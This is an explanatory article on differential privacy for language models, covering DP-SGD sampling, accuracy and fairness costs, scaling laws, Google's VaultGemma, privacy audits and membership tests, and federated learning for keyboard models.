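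Developers usually train many trial models to find good settings, and each trial on the private data uses that data again. Ponomareva and colleagues ask developers to state whether their ε covers those trials or only the final run.

### Why the batches must be random

With q = 0.01, any one example sits out about 99 steps in 100, and an observer doesn't know which. That uncertainty strengthens the guarantee, an effect called privacy amplification. Suppose a step would have a guarantee of ε for an example that was certain to be in the batch, and let p be the probability of some result without that example. If the example is in the dataset but enters the batch only with probability q, the probability of the result is at most

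(1 − q) × p + q × e^ε × p = [1 + q(e^ε − 1)] × p

For ε = 1 and q = 0.01, the factor in square brackets is 1.017, so sampling reduces ε to 0.017. For ε = 8, the same sampling reduces ε only to about 3.4, because sampling helps much less when there is little noise.

This calculation assumes that the program picks each example independently, a method called Poisson sampling. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into equal batches, because picking records at random from a huge dataset is slow and the hardware works best with batches of a fixed size. But shuffling puts every example in exactly one batch per pass, so the observer knows that the program used it. The observer can also narrow down which batch contained the example by ruling out batches that look normal.

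Abadi and colleagues wrote that they shuffled the data in practice but assumed independent (Poisson) sampling to simplify the analysis. Many later developers did the same. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how much this can matter. For one pass of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and a δ of 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but above 10.99 with shuffling. An observer who starts with a 50% suspicion can become at most 88% certain if ε is 1.96, but can reach 99.998% if it is 10.99. A developer who shuffled but published 1.96 would be giving a false guarantee, even if the clipping and noise were implemented perfectly.

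The gap also appears in tests of trained models. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured leakage of up to four times the stated ε, though often only with small batches and powerful attackers. For one image model with a stated ε of 1, they measured an ε of 3.46 with batches of 100 examples and 0.96 with batches of 1,000.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large implementations still use shuffling. A developer who shuffles can at least disclose this and also publish the ε without amplification, as Ponomareva and colleagues recommend. Sampling the way the analysis assumes is better. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) found no earlier case of Poisson sampling on a massive dataset, but *VaultGemma* has since used a close approximation that keeps batches the same size by padding short ones and trimming long ones. Another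 family of methods, DP-FTRL, doesn't need random sampling because the noise it adds in later steps partly cancels the noise from earlier ones.

### Where to apply DP

A developer can apply DP when pretraining or fine-tuning a model, making synthetic data, or answering queries. The guarantee covers only the data used in that step.

| Where the developer applies DP | Whose data the guarantee covers | Whose data it leaves out |
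|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | People in the pretraining data | People in data that the developer adds later without DP |
| Fine-tuning | People in the fine-tuning data, such as a hospital's patients | People in the pretraining data |
| Making synthetic data | People in the records from which the generator learned with DP | People in the generator's own pretraining data, if that stage had no DP |
| Answering queries | People in the training data or database behind the noisy answers | Everyone, if the model or database itself leaks |

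To protect pretraining data, the developer uses DP-SGD from the first step of pretraining. Fine-tuning the model later without DP doesn't undo this protection, because it is only post-processing with respect to the pretraining data. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can leave a gap because developers derive its vocabulary from text too. *VaultGemma* uses a tokenizer built without DP.

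**Fine-tuning** with DP follows the same steps but starts from the weights of a model pretrained without DP. DP papers often call the pretraining data "public", which means only that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover it (see the glossary). A web page with somebody's home address can therefore count as public data.

**Synthetic data.** The developer trains a generator with DP on real records, for example by fine-tuning a language model on patient notes, then uses it to write invented notes. Researchers can read these, share them and train any model on them without adding more noise. For tables of ages and diagnoses, some methods instead count how often certain values occur together, add noise to the counts and generate rows to match. In 2023, Ponomareva and colleagues considered methods for text and images immature. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (Yang and Zhu, 2026), a review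 of the field, mentions a newer method for program code.

Synthetic data generated without DP has no privacy guarantee, because the generator may have memorized real notes and copied them. Even with DP, an invented patient can resemble a real one by chance, but the real patient's record will have had little influence on the resemblance.

In private prediction, the operator withholds the model and adds noise to its answers. A common method splits the training data into separate parts and trains a model on each. The models vote on every question, and the operator adds noise to the vote count. Each record is in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If nearly all the models agree, the noise rarely changes the answer.

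But each answer weakens the overall privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.1 per answer, simple composition reaches ε = 8 after 80 answers, so the operator has to limit the number of questions. The PATE method avoids this limit by using a fixed number of votes to label examples that don't need protection, then training a new model on those labels, which can answer any number of questions. PATE's original experiments used 250 voting models, however, and training that many large language models would be far too expensive.

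For generated text, every token counts as an answer. Yang and Zhu analyze an AI agent that looks up records in a company's database while it writes. They assume that changing one record shifts the model's score for any possible next token by at most Δ. At temperature T, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, each token has an ε of at most 2Δ/T, and a message of L tokens has an ε of at most 2ΔL/T. With Δ = 0.01 and T = 1, a message of 300 tokens could reach ε = 6.

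The privacy protection depends on Δ being small, and an ordinary model doesn't enforce that. If a user asks for a patient's diagnosis and the agent has just retrieved it, that one record can change the scores greatly. Even where Δ is small, the protection covers only the people in the database, not those in the model's training data.

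## What differential privacy costs in accuracy and computing

DP-SGD usually makes a model less accurate than ordinary training on the same data, and it takes far more computing to get good results. Both drawbacks come from the steps that provide the privacy, which are clipping each example's gradient and adding noise to the sum.

### Why rare examples lose the most

Clipping shrinks the largest gradients, which tend to come from the examples the model handles worst. The noise added after clipping is too small to hide a pattern that thousands of examples in a batch share, such as a rule of grammar. But it can easily hide a fact or a kind of person that appears in only two or three examples, because each example contributes just one clipped gradient.

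Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, used handwritten digits to show that DP can reduce accuracy more for rare classes than for common ones. They removed most of the 8s from a standard dataset, leaving 500 among about 55,000 images. A model trained without DP still recognized 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With DP, at ε = 6.2, the model recognized 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s. A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s, and early in training their average gradient had a length of about 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. Clipping every gradient to a length of 1 therefore reduced the 8s' influence much more. With clipping but no noise, the model still recognized 93% of the 8s, so most of the loss came from the combination of clipping and noise.

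Differential privacy (DP) can reduce accuracy more for groups that are underrepresented in the training data. When a gender classifier was trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, DP reduced its accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. DP also reduced the accuracy of a classifier that labeled tweets as positive or negative more for tweets in African-American English, which made up about 1,000 of the 61,000 tweets.

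Later work found that small groups often lose more accuracy. In one test in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on the common classes and by 68 on the rare one. On two other datasets, the minority group did not always lose more. Some researchers suspected that the unequal losses came from reusing settings that suit ordinary training. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six datasets, with up to 384 combinations of settings on each. Choosing settings for DP sometimes gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness, but it did not reliably remove the unequal losses. Choosing them also uses the private data again, which weakens the privacy guarantee.

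Archbold, Hassan and Cheung also found mixed results in *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (November 2026). They trained image generators on two collections of faces, with and without DP, then trained classifiers on the generated faces and measured how well these recognized each group or feature in real photos. On one collection, at ε = 10, rarer groups clearly lost more accuracy (a correlation of −0.73 between a group's share of the data and its loss). On the other there was no clear relationship, and fairly common features such as smiles and eyeglasses lost a lot. Archbold and colleagues suggest that features visible in only a small part of the face may be more vulnerable to noise. At ε = 1 the relationship disappeared from the first collection too, but the classifiers were barely better than guessing, so there was little left to compare. Developers can't predict a group's accuracy loss from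 its size alone and have to measure each group separately.

### Why larger batches help

Because DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by the batch size, a larger batch dilutes the noise. The noise-batch ratio measures how much noise remains:

noise-batch ratio = σ / B

Here σ is the noise multiplier and B is the expected number of examples in a batch. When the clipping norm is 1, the ratio σ/B is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry of the average gradient. In the earlier toy example, with σ = 1 and a batch of two, it was 0.5. For VaultGemma it was 0.614 / 517,989, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

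The ratio has to be that small because every weight gets its own noise. For a model with M weights, the total length of the noise is about √M times the ratio. VaultGemma has a billion weights, so its noise was about 0.04 long at each step, while the average clipped gradient is at most 1 long. If Google had used the same noise multiplier with batches of 1,024, the noise would have been about 19 long. A model can still learn with that much noise, because the noise partly cancels out over many steps, but it learns much more slowly.

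Larger batches also weaken privacy if the dataset stays the same size, because each example is in the batch more often. The developer then has to raise σ to keep the same ε. At first B grows much faster than σ, so the ratio σ/B falls, but the benefit eventually fades unless the developer also collects more data or accepts a higher ε.

Training with differential privacy also takes more computing. In 2019, calculating a separate gradient for every example was slow. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed about four days to train an image classifier that took eight hours without differential privacy. Better software has since removed most of that overhead, and the extra computing now goes mainly into processing more examples per step.

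### Scaling laws for private training

A scaling law predicts a model's final loss from the resources used to train it. Developers use such laws to decide how large a model to train before they spend the money. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides these laws for training with DP.

The researchers trained versions of BERT, an early language model that fills in hidden words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million weights. For each size, they tried three learning rates and 18 noise-batch ratios, plus training without noise. They trained for up to 128,000 steps and recorded the loss every 100 steps. All the main runs used batches of 1,024 examples. To estimate the effect of larger batches, they reduced the noise instead of changing the batch size, assuming that the noise matters far more than which examples are in a batch.

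From these measurements they built a function that predicts the loss from the number of weights M, the number of steps T and the noise-batch ratio. First they smoothed the data so that the loss always fell with more steps and rose with more noise. They extended each curve past its last step by fitting

loss = E + A / T^α

where E is the level the loss approaches in very long training, and A and α describe how fast it gets there. Between the measured points they interpolated.

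A developer can use the result as follows:

1. Decide on the available computing, the number of people in the dataset, and ε and δ.
2. List the combinations of M, B and T that use exactly that much computing. The number of arithmetic operations is about 6 × M × B × S × T, where S is the number of tokens per example.
3. For each combination, calculate the least noise that satisfies the guarantee, and from it the noise-batch ratio.
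4. Look up the predicted loss and pick the combination with the lowest.

The best model trained with DP is much smaller than the best one trained without it. With 10²² operations and data from 100 million people, it has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion without DP. A smaller model leaves room for the large batches that DP training needs to dilute the noise. The formula in step 2 multiplies M by B, so a model ten times larger must use batches a tenth as large. For ε between 1 and 10, the best models typically train on 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per weight, whereas the usual advice without DP is about 20.

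Even a much weaker privacy guarantee doesn't restore the ratio of training tokens to model weights that works best in ordinary training. At ε = 1,000, which McKenna and colleagues say gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio still looked more like the one for ε = 1 than the one for ordinary training.

More computing does not always produce a better model, either. With data from 10 million people and ε = 1, the loss stops improving at about 3.73, after 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Relaxing ε to 4 lowers that minimum to 2.81. Keeping ε = 1 and collecting data from ten times as many people lowers it to 2.26, though reaching that loss takes over 100 times as much computing as reaching 3.73. Companies with a lot of data therefore have an advantage when training models with strong privacy.

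The batch-size shortcut is the weakest part of the method. When the team varied the real batch size at a fixed noise-batch ratio, smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss, which they could not explain. The laws also come from one family of models with fewer than a billion weights.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a test of whether the approach works on a larger and more modern kind of model. Google trained the model's billion weights with DP from the first step of pretraining. The paper *VaultGemma* describes refinements to the scaling laws, including a better way to choose the learning rate. The model's final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

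Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Each step used an expected 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The chips could not process so many at once, so each chip handled four sequences at a time and did this 64 times before the program updated the weights. In total, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, which is about four times the size of the dataset and about 53,000 tokens for every weight. Google kept the sequences short so that it could use larger batches. As a result, the finished model accepts at most 1,024 tokens of input, or roughly 750 words.

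The guarantee for each sequence is an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This δ is roughly 1 divided by the number of sequences in the dataset, which is about 13 billion, but the usual advice is to choose a δ well below that. Google also included some documents up to seven times. For a short document that appears in seven sequences, the group privacy rule weakens the guarantee to an ε of 14 and a δ of about 0.0009.

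Google compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size, and with the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | VaultGemma (1 billion weights, DP) | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Hard school science questions | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
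| HellaSwag | Choosing how a description continues | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SocialIQA | Understanding social situations | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions without answer choices | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 on all seven tests. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four choices, it barely beats guessing. GPT-2's score on that test may be a mistake, since it is higher than Gemma 3's. Google concludes that private training in 2025 produced models about as useful as nonprivate models from roughly five years earlier, which fits most of the results in the table.

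DP is only one cause of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3. VaultGemma also uses the data and much of the design of Gemma 2, an older generation, and was trained on shorter sequences. Measuring the effect of DP properly would require comparing VaultGemma with a model that has the same data, design and computing but was trained without clipping or noise.

VaultGemma seems to have no larger successor so far. In its model card, Google claims only that VaultGemma was, to its knowledge, the largest open model of its kind at release. In May 2026, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu still knew of no other publicly available language model pretrained with DP-SGD (*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*). They also tested whether differential privacy made VaultGemma less prejudiced. When they compared the probabilities it gave to pairs of sentences, it favored stereotypes less than ordinary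 Gemma models did. It was not consistently fairer when it wrote text, answered questions or made predictions about people.

### Missing facts and invented ones

VaultGemma lost the most accuracy on TriviaQA, where it got fewer than a third as many answers right as Gemma 3. Some of this loss follows from the privacy guarantee itself. Google explains in its post announcing *VaultGemma* that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one training sequence. This applies to harmless facts, such as a minor poet's birthplace, as well as private ones, such as a patient's diagnosis.

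A model that hasn't learned a fact may leave it out or make something up. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues tested this in September 2026 in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI and 231 about science that were newer than GPT-J's pretraining data. They then had the model write the text of those articles from their titles. Another language model split each text into single claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that passed.

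| GPT-J model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

The gains from fine-tuning were small, so even small losses from DP removed much of them. At ε = 16 the model kept less than half of the improvement on each topic, and at ε = 8 it showed no improvement on AI. All the differences between fine-tuning with and without DP were statistically significant except the one for AI articles at ε = 16.

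Five graduate students also rated claims from a sample of the AI articles, because the automatic checker makes mistakes. In the better half of the sample, they found support in the source for 54% of the claims from the model without DP and 32% of those from the model with ε = 16.

Ramesh and colleagues gave VaultGemma the same task. On the AI articles, 43.2% of its claims passed, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 27.7% for GPT-2. On the science articles, VaultGemma (39.5%) scored about the same as GPT-2 (39.1%), even though GPT-2 is older than all those articles and VaultGemma had probably trained on them.

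One hypothesis is that noise makes the model's next-token predictions less certain. After fine-tuning with DP, GPT-J spread its probability over more tokens, and more so at ε = 8 than at ε = 16. Some of that probability goes to wrong names and dates, which the model then sometimes outputs.

In a final experiment, a small GPT-2 trained on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass through the data, over 15 passes. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none, not even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total.

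This explains part of VaultGemma's poor recall, but how large a part is unclear. The GPT-J test is the cleanest evidence that DP prevents a model from picking up new facts, because its models differ only in DP. The comparison with Gemma 3 has the same flaw as Google's benchmarks, since the two models' recipes differ. Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's training data, also beat it on all the articles, but it has twice as many weights. The 900 repetitions are not a general threshold. VaultGemma learned many facts despite a stricter ε of 2, because its dataset and batches were vastly larger. How much a model learns depends on the noise-batch ratio, which can vary widely at the same ε.

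### When fine-tuning with DP costs little

DP reduces accuracy less in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because the model has already learned the language and most of the facts it needs. McKenna and colleagues note that fine-tuning a pretrained model with DP often gives the best balance of privacy and usefulness in practice. The GPT-J experiment partly supports this. On 250 Wikipedia articles from its pretraining data, the model did about as well after fine-tuning with DP as after fine-tuning without it. A hospital may therefore lose little by using DP if it mainly wants a model to adopt the format of its discharge letters, but it may lose most of the benefit if it wants the model to learn about rare conditions from its patient notes.

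*LLM-CEG* (Mivule, 2026) even reports that DP improved a model. Mivule fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million weights, on 300 synthetic patient records and measured its perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. A perplexity of 120 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 120 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The perplexity was 179.91 without DP, compared with 119.63 at ε = 8, 121.27 at ε = 2 and 121.97 at ε = 0.5.

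The model without DP is a weak baseline, however. It was trained ten times on the same 300 short, repetitive records, and its training loss fell to 0.15, a sign that it had nearly memorized them and was getting worse at ordinary English. Developers normally prevent this by stopping earlier. A fair comparison would use the model without DP after a single pass, when its training loss was 1.00, slightly below the 1.04 that the ε = 8 model reached after ten.

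Mivule also gives no perplexity for DistilGPT-2 before fine-tuning. The private models may have kept their ability to predict English text only because the noise stopped them from learning much. At ε = 0.5, the final training loss was still 6.08, so that model had learned little about the records. The experiment shows that DP can protect a model from overfitting when a developer trains too long on too little data, but it didn't test whether the private models would be any good at clinical work.

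Perplexity also doesn't reliably show a loss of factual accuracy, which is the damage that matters most in a hospital. In the GPT-J experiment, the model fine-tuned with ε = 16 often had lower perplexity on the science articles than the model without DP, but it got fewer of the facts right.

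## Testing how much a trained model reveals

A stated ε is reliable only if the software and the calculation behind it are correct, and some developers who shuffled their batches have published values that were too low. In a privacy audit, a separate check, testers attack the trained model, measure how often they succeed, and calculate the smallest ε that could have allowed that success rate.

### How an audit works

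Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, audited a model that they had fine-tuned on the Enron emails, a public archive of a bankrupt company's mail. Their membership test has five steps:

1. **Write test records.** A language model generates 6,000 invented texts suited to the email data, with its randomness turned up so that the wording is unusual. Unusual text has a stronger effect on the weights, which makes it easier to detect. Testers call such records canaries.
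2. **Plant half of them.** 3,000 canaries go into the training data, and the other 3,000 stay out for comparison.
3. **Train the model** as usual.
4. **Score every canary.** The score is the amount by which fine-tuning raised the logarithm of the text's probability.
5. **Guess.** The testers choose a threshold and guess that every canary above it was in the training data. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of planted canaries they flag, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the others they flag by mistake.

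Differential privacy limits how far apart these two rates can be. In the definition, let S be all the models that would lead the testers to flag a certain canary. The probability of getting such a model is the TPR if the canary was in the training data and the FPR if it wasn't. So TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the testers flag 5% of the planted canaries and 0.1% of the others. With a δ of 10⁻⁵, which is too small to matter here, the ratio is about 50, so ε must be at least its natural logarithm, about 3.9. A developer who had promised ε = 2 would be wrong, because ε = 2 allows a TPR of only about 0.74% at that FPR. The test disproves the guarantee even though the testers missed 95% of the planted canaries, because DP also limits how accurate rare, confident guesses can be.

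But both rates are estimates, and an FPR of 0.1% on 3,000 unplanted canaries means three false positives. If the canaries count as independent trials, using standard 95% confidence limits for each rate lowers the result from 3.9 to about 2.8.

Early auditors trained a model many times, with and without the test examples, or "canaries". *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes a later method, which plants many canaries in a single training run. This makes audits practical for large models, but it requires different statistical methods because all the canaries influence the same weights.

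Testers can also plant a canary several times to measure how much protection text loses when it is repeated. Repeating a real person's record would put that person at greater risk. Mitchell and colleagues also audit synthetic data by training a second model on it and checking that model for signs of the canaries. This can detect a canary that slightly changed the wording of the synthetic data as a whole, even if no synthetic text copies it.

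### Why a low result proves little

An audit produces a lower bound on ε. A result of 3.9 disproves a guarantee of ε = 2, but a result of 0.1 doesn't prove that ε is 0.1, because a stronger attack might produce a higher result.

In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), audits of an image model trained with ε = 8 gave a lower bound on ε of about 0.15 when the canaries were random images. With ε = 4 the bound was 0.17, so the audit results didn't show which model had the stronger guarantee. Canaries designed to be easy to detect, together with a newer way of calculating the bound, gave bounds several times higher than those in earlier work.

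Stronger attackers get much closer to the proven value. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, researchers have come within about 30% of it, in some cases by letting the attacker control a canary's gradient directly. Real attackers can rarely do that, but the result means the proven value isn't simply an overestimate.

The same paper presents a defense that improves a model's audit results. During training, it filters out examples that look like outliers, as canaries usually do. The audited ε drops to about 0 with little loss of accuracy, while the proven ε stays the same. The paper doesn't settle whether the model leaks less than the proof allows or current audits miss some of the leakage.

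### Two tests of VaultGemma

Google and a group at the University of Illinois tested VaultGemma for memorization and got very different results. Neither test was strictly an audit, because neither used canaries or calculated a bound on ε.

In *VaultGemma*, Google tested for memorization using about a million passages sampled from the training data. Google gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued with the next 50. The test detected no memorization, even when Google counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy had memorized some passages.

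*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) used the same lengths but chose passages that a model was more likely to have memorized. It started with a benchmark of 15,000 passages from the Pile, a large public dataset, and kept 14,460. Each of these occurs at least five times in the Pile, and its first half has only one continuation there. The table shows the percentage of passages that each model completed.

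| Model | Exact, one try | Up to 10% different, one try | Exact, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | 7.6 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7 | 18.2 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6 | 21.2 | – |

At least some of this is real memorization. In one case, VaultGemma received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a code that software computes from a file, and correctly produced the second half, which nobody can work out from the first.

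The result still doesn't refute the guarantee of ε ≤ 2. Each copy of a repeated text counts as a separate unit, so under the group privacy rule the protection weakens quickly as the number of copies grows. Five copies wouldn't explain the result, because the rule would still limit the chance of an otherwise unguessable completion to about 1 in 80,000. But from eleven copies on, the δ in the rule exceeds 1 and the guarantee no longer excludes any outcome. Google sampled some documents up to seven times, so two web pages containing the same passage could be enough to reach eleven copies. A passage with five or more copies in the Pile may also have many more in Google's much larger dataset.

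Google's result also fits the guarantee, since most text in a random sample probably has few copies. Finding no memorization in a million passages is also compatible with a true rate of up to about three per million, which could mean tens of thousands of memorized sequences among the roughly 13 billion in the dataset. On its product page for *VaultGemma*, Google says the model uses DP to "prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples", which is more than the guarantee covers for repeated text.

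The 7.6% figure also has problems. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't check whether all the passages occurred in it, or how often. The passages are also unusually easy to extract, because Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), the source of the benchmark, chose only passages whose endings another model, GPT-Neo, could already reproduce. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DP either. Gemma 2 2B was trained on a similar mixture of data but has twice as many weights as VaultGemma, and larger models tend to memorize more. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data.

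Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 short prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two answers contained information that matched real people. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence because they couldn't check whether the information was in the training data. Many of the 200 prompts were also repeats, since the six templates and ten names listed in the paper make only 60 different prompts. The repeats produced the same answers because the model always gave its most likely one.

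An outsider can't run a proper audit to determine how much a trained model reveals, because canaries have to be in the data before training starts. In *Two numbers from VaultGemma*, Dreben (2026) knew of no mature way to audit a DP-pretrained model without the developer's help.

### Repeated details in fine-tuning

Controlled experiments can show how much repetition affects what a model reveals, because the testers know how many times each detail appears in the training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset, each between one and 50 times. They then gave the model the text that came before each detail and checked whether the detail appeared in the answer.

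Without DP, at ten copies, Llama 3.2 1B revealed 64% of the details and Gemma 2 2B revealed 88%, while Gemma 3 1B revealed almost none. VaultGemma resisted longest, but at 50 copies it revealed 46% of these details, which its pretraining guarantee doesn't cover. Clipping gradients without adding noise reduced how much some models revealed, but not others. At 50 copies, it raised Gemma 3's rate from 62% to 83%.

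With DP at ε = 5, none of the 9,600 attempts across the four models succeeded, even for details with 50 copies. Under the group privacy rule, those details have an ε of 250, so the attack failed even where the guarantee offered no meaningful protection.

One reason may be that some of the models learned very little. On a test with three possible answers, VaultGemma's accuracy fell from 54% without DP to 32%, no better than guessing. But Gemma 2 2B also revealed nothing, though it still got 74% right, down from 87%. The small batches of 64 examples probably matter too, since they dilute the noise far less than the huge batches used to pretrain VaultGemma. Noor and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still recover something.

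### Why many membership tests were unreliable

Outsiders can't plant canaries, but they can test whether a model was trained on a given text. To measure how well such a membership test works, researchers need texts that were in the training data and similar texts that weren't. Many early studies used older web pages for the first group and pages written after the model's training for the second. The two groups then differed in much more than membership, so a test could appear to work just by telling old pages from new ones, for instance by detecting mentions of a recent election.

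*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) cites research in which "blind" methods, which never query the model, did far better than published attacks on the same texts. The published attacks may therefore have been detecting a text's age or style. *CheckMIABench* avoids this problem by using models with public training data and saved intermediate versions. It compares texts used before a certain point in training with texts used after it, both drawn from the same data mixture.

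In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched training texts and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. They also removed unseen texts that shared too many phrases with the training data. A classifier that counted words without querying the model then scored an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. AUC is the chance that a random training text ranks above a random unseen one. The best of 18 membership tests averaged 0.68. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, scores changed by as much as 0.42, enough to make a useless test look excellent or a decent one look worse than guessing.

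Scores varied with the kind of text, and curated math problems were by far the easiest to detect. Larger models were more vulnerable up to 13 billion weights, but not beyond that.

An AUC of 0.68 is close to what Hayes and colleagues found with an attack that needs much more computation, which compares the target model with 128 other models trained for the purpose. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack ranked as most likely to be training data, 287 weren't. For many other texts, the result was nearly random and could change if the developer trained the same model again with the data in a different order. Texts from late in training were easier to detect than earlier ones.

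A writer therefore can't rely on a membership test to find out whether a company used one of their articles to pretrain a model on a huge dataset, because a positive result may be wrong and a negative one is weak evidence that the article wasn't used. Membership tests can work much better after fine-tuning without DP. They had AUCs above 0.96 on several of Noor and colleagues' models, so the weak results for pretraining don't show that a hospital's fine-tuned model is safe. But even for fine-tuned models, a test that was good at detecting membership was almost useless for predicting which details the model would reveal.

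### What leakage tests say about choosing ε

Mivule also ran a membership test on the small model fine-tuned on synthetic patient records, using the 300 training records and 200 unseen ones. Without DP, the AUC was 0.876. With DP, it was 0.515 at ε = 8, 0.516 at ε = 2 and 0.513 at ε = 0.5. Mivule concludes that ε = 8 is the best choice because it gives essentially the same protection in practice as ε = 0.5 and keeps the model more useful.

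The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. With so few records, an AUC could differ from 0.5 by about 0.05 through chance alone, so the attack detected nothing in any of the three models. Its accuracy was just over 60%, but labelling every record a training record would have scored about the same, because 60% of them were. A stronger attack might have found a difference between the models. Their privacy guarantees do differ. Ignoring δ, an attacker who is 50% sure that a record was used in training can become at most 62% sure at ε = 0.5, but up to 99.97% sure at ε = 8.

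Noor and colleagues likewise found little difference in measured leakage between ε = 3, 5 and 8. The large drop came from using DP at all. This is a good reason to choose ε = 8 over no DP when a stricter value would ruin the model, but not to choose it over ε = 2 when both models would work well enough.

*Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) shows that models with the same ε can leak different amounts, depending on settings such as the batch size and learning rate. A developer who audits one model therefore can't assume the result holds for the next, even if ε hasn't changed.

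A hospital could first decide how much an attacker may learn about one patient from all of that patient's notes combined, and then use the smallest ε at which the model still gets its medical facts right. An audit can then catch software errors or show that one set of training settings leaks more than another. If the audit's attack finds nothing, the hospital still has no reason to raise ε, because the released model may face better attacks for years.

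## Learning from users' devices without collecting their data

Federated learning trains a model on text that stays on people's phones. The phones do part of the training and send back only the resulting changes to the weights. Google and Apple have used federated learning for features such as keyboard suggestions, which work best if the model learns from the kind of messages people type.

### One round of training

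Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* how Google trained the models behind Gboard, its Android keyboard. Training consists of many rounds like this one:

1. The server finds at least 6,500 phones that are charging and on an unmetered connection, and sends them the current weights.
2. Each phone splits its stored text into batches and trains the model on them.
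3. The phone subtracts the old weights from the new ones. The difference is its update.
4. The phone sends its update to the server, which averages all the updates and uses the average to change the shared weights.

Suppose one weight is 2.0, and training on three phones changes it to 2.3, 1.9 and 2.4. The updates are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so if the server applies the average in full, the new weight is 2.2. Training repeats this process in rounds, and Google's models took between 430 and 3,600 rounds.

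### What an update reveals

In the Gboard models, each word in the vocabulary has its own 96 weights, which the model uses when that word appears in the input. Training on a phone changes those weights only if the word occurs in the phone's text. If the weights for "chemotherapy" have changed, somebody typed "chemotherapy" on that phone. Anyone who can read a phone's whole update can therefore list many of the words typed on that phone.

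Working out the order of the words takes more effort. An attacker can guess a sentence, compute the update it would have produced, and keep adjusting the guess until that update matches the one the phone sent. This works best when the phone trained on very little text, because with more text, one update combines the effects of many sentences.

### Adding up updates without reading them

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without learning any single one. Suppose two phones hold the numbers 5 and 7 and share a secret random number, called a mask, say 100. The first phone adds the mask to its number and sends 105, and the second subtracts the mask and sends −93. The server adds the two and gets 12, but doesn't learn the 5 or the 7.

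For the masks to hide the numbers completely, the arithmetic has to wrap around like a clock. On a clock with 1,000 positions, −93 becomes 907, and 105 + 907 = 1,012, which wraps around to 12. If every mask from 0 to 999 is equally likely, the 105 could hide any number on the clock. Real updates contain fractions, so the phones first multiply them by a large constant and round them to whole numbers.

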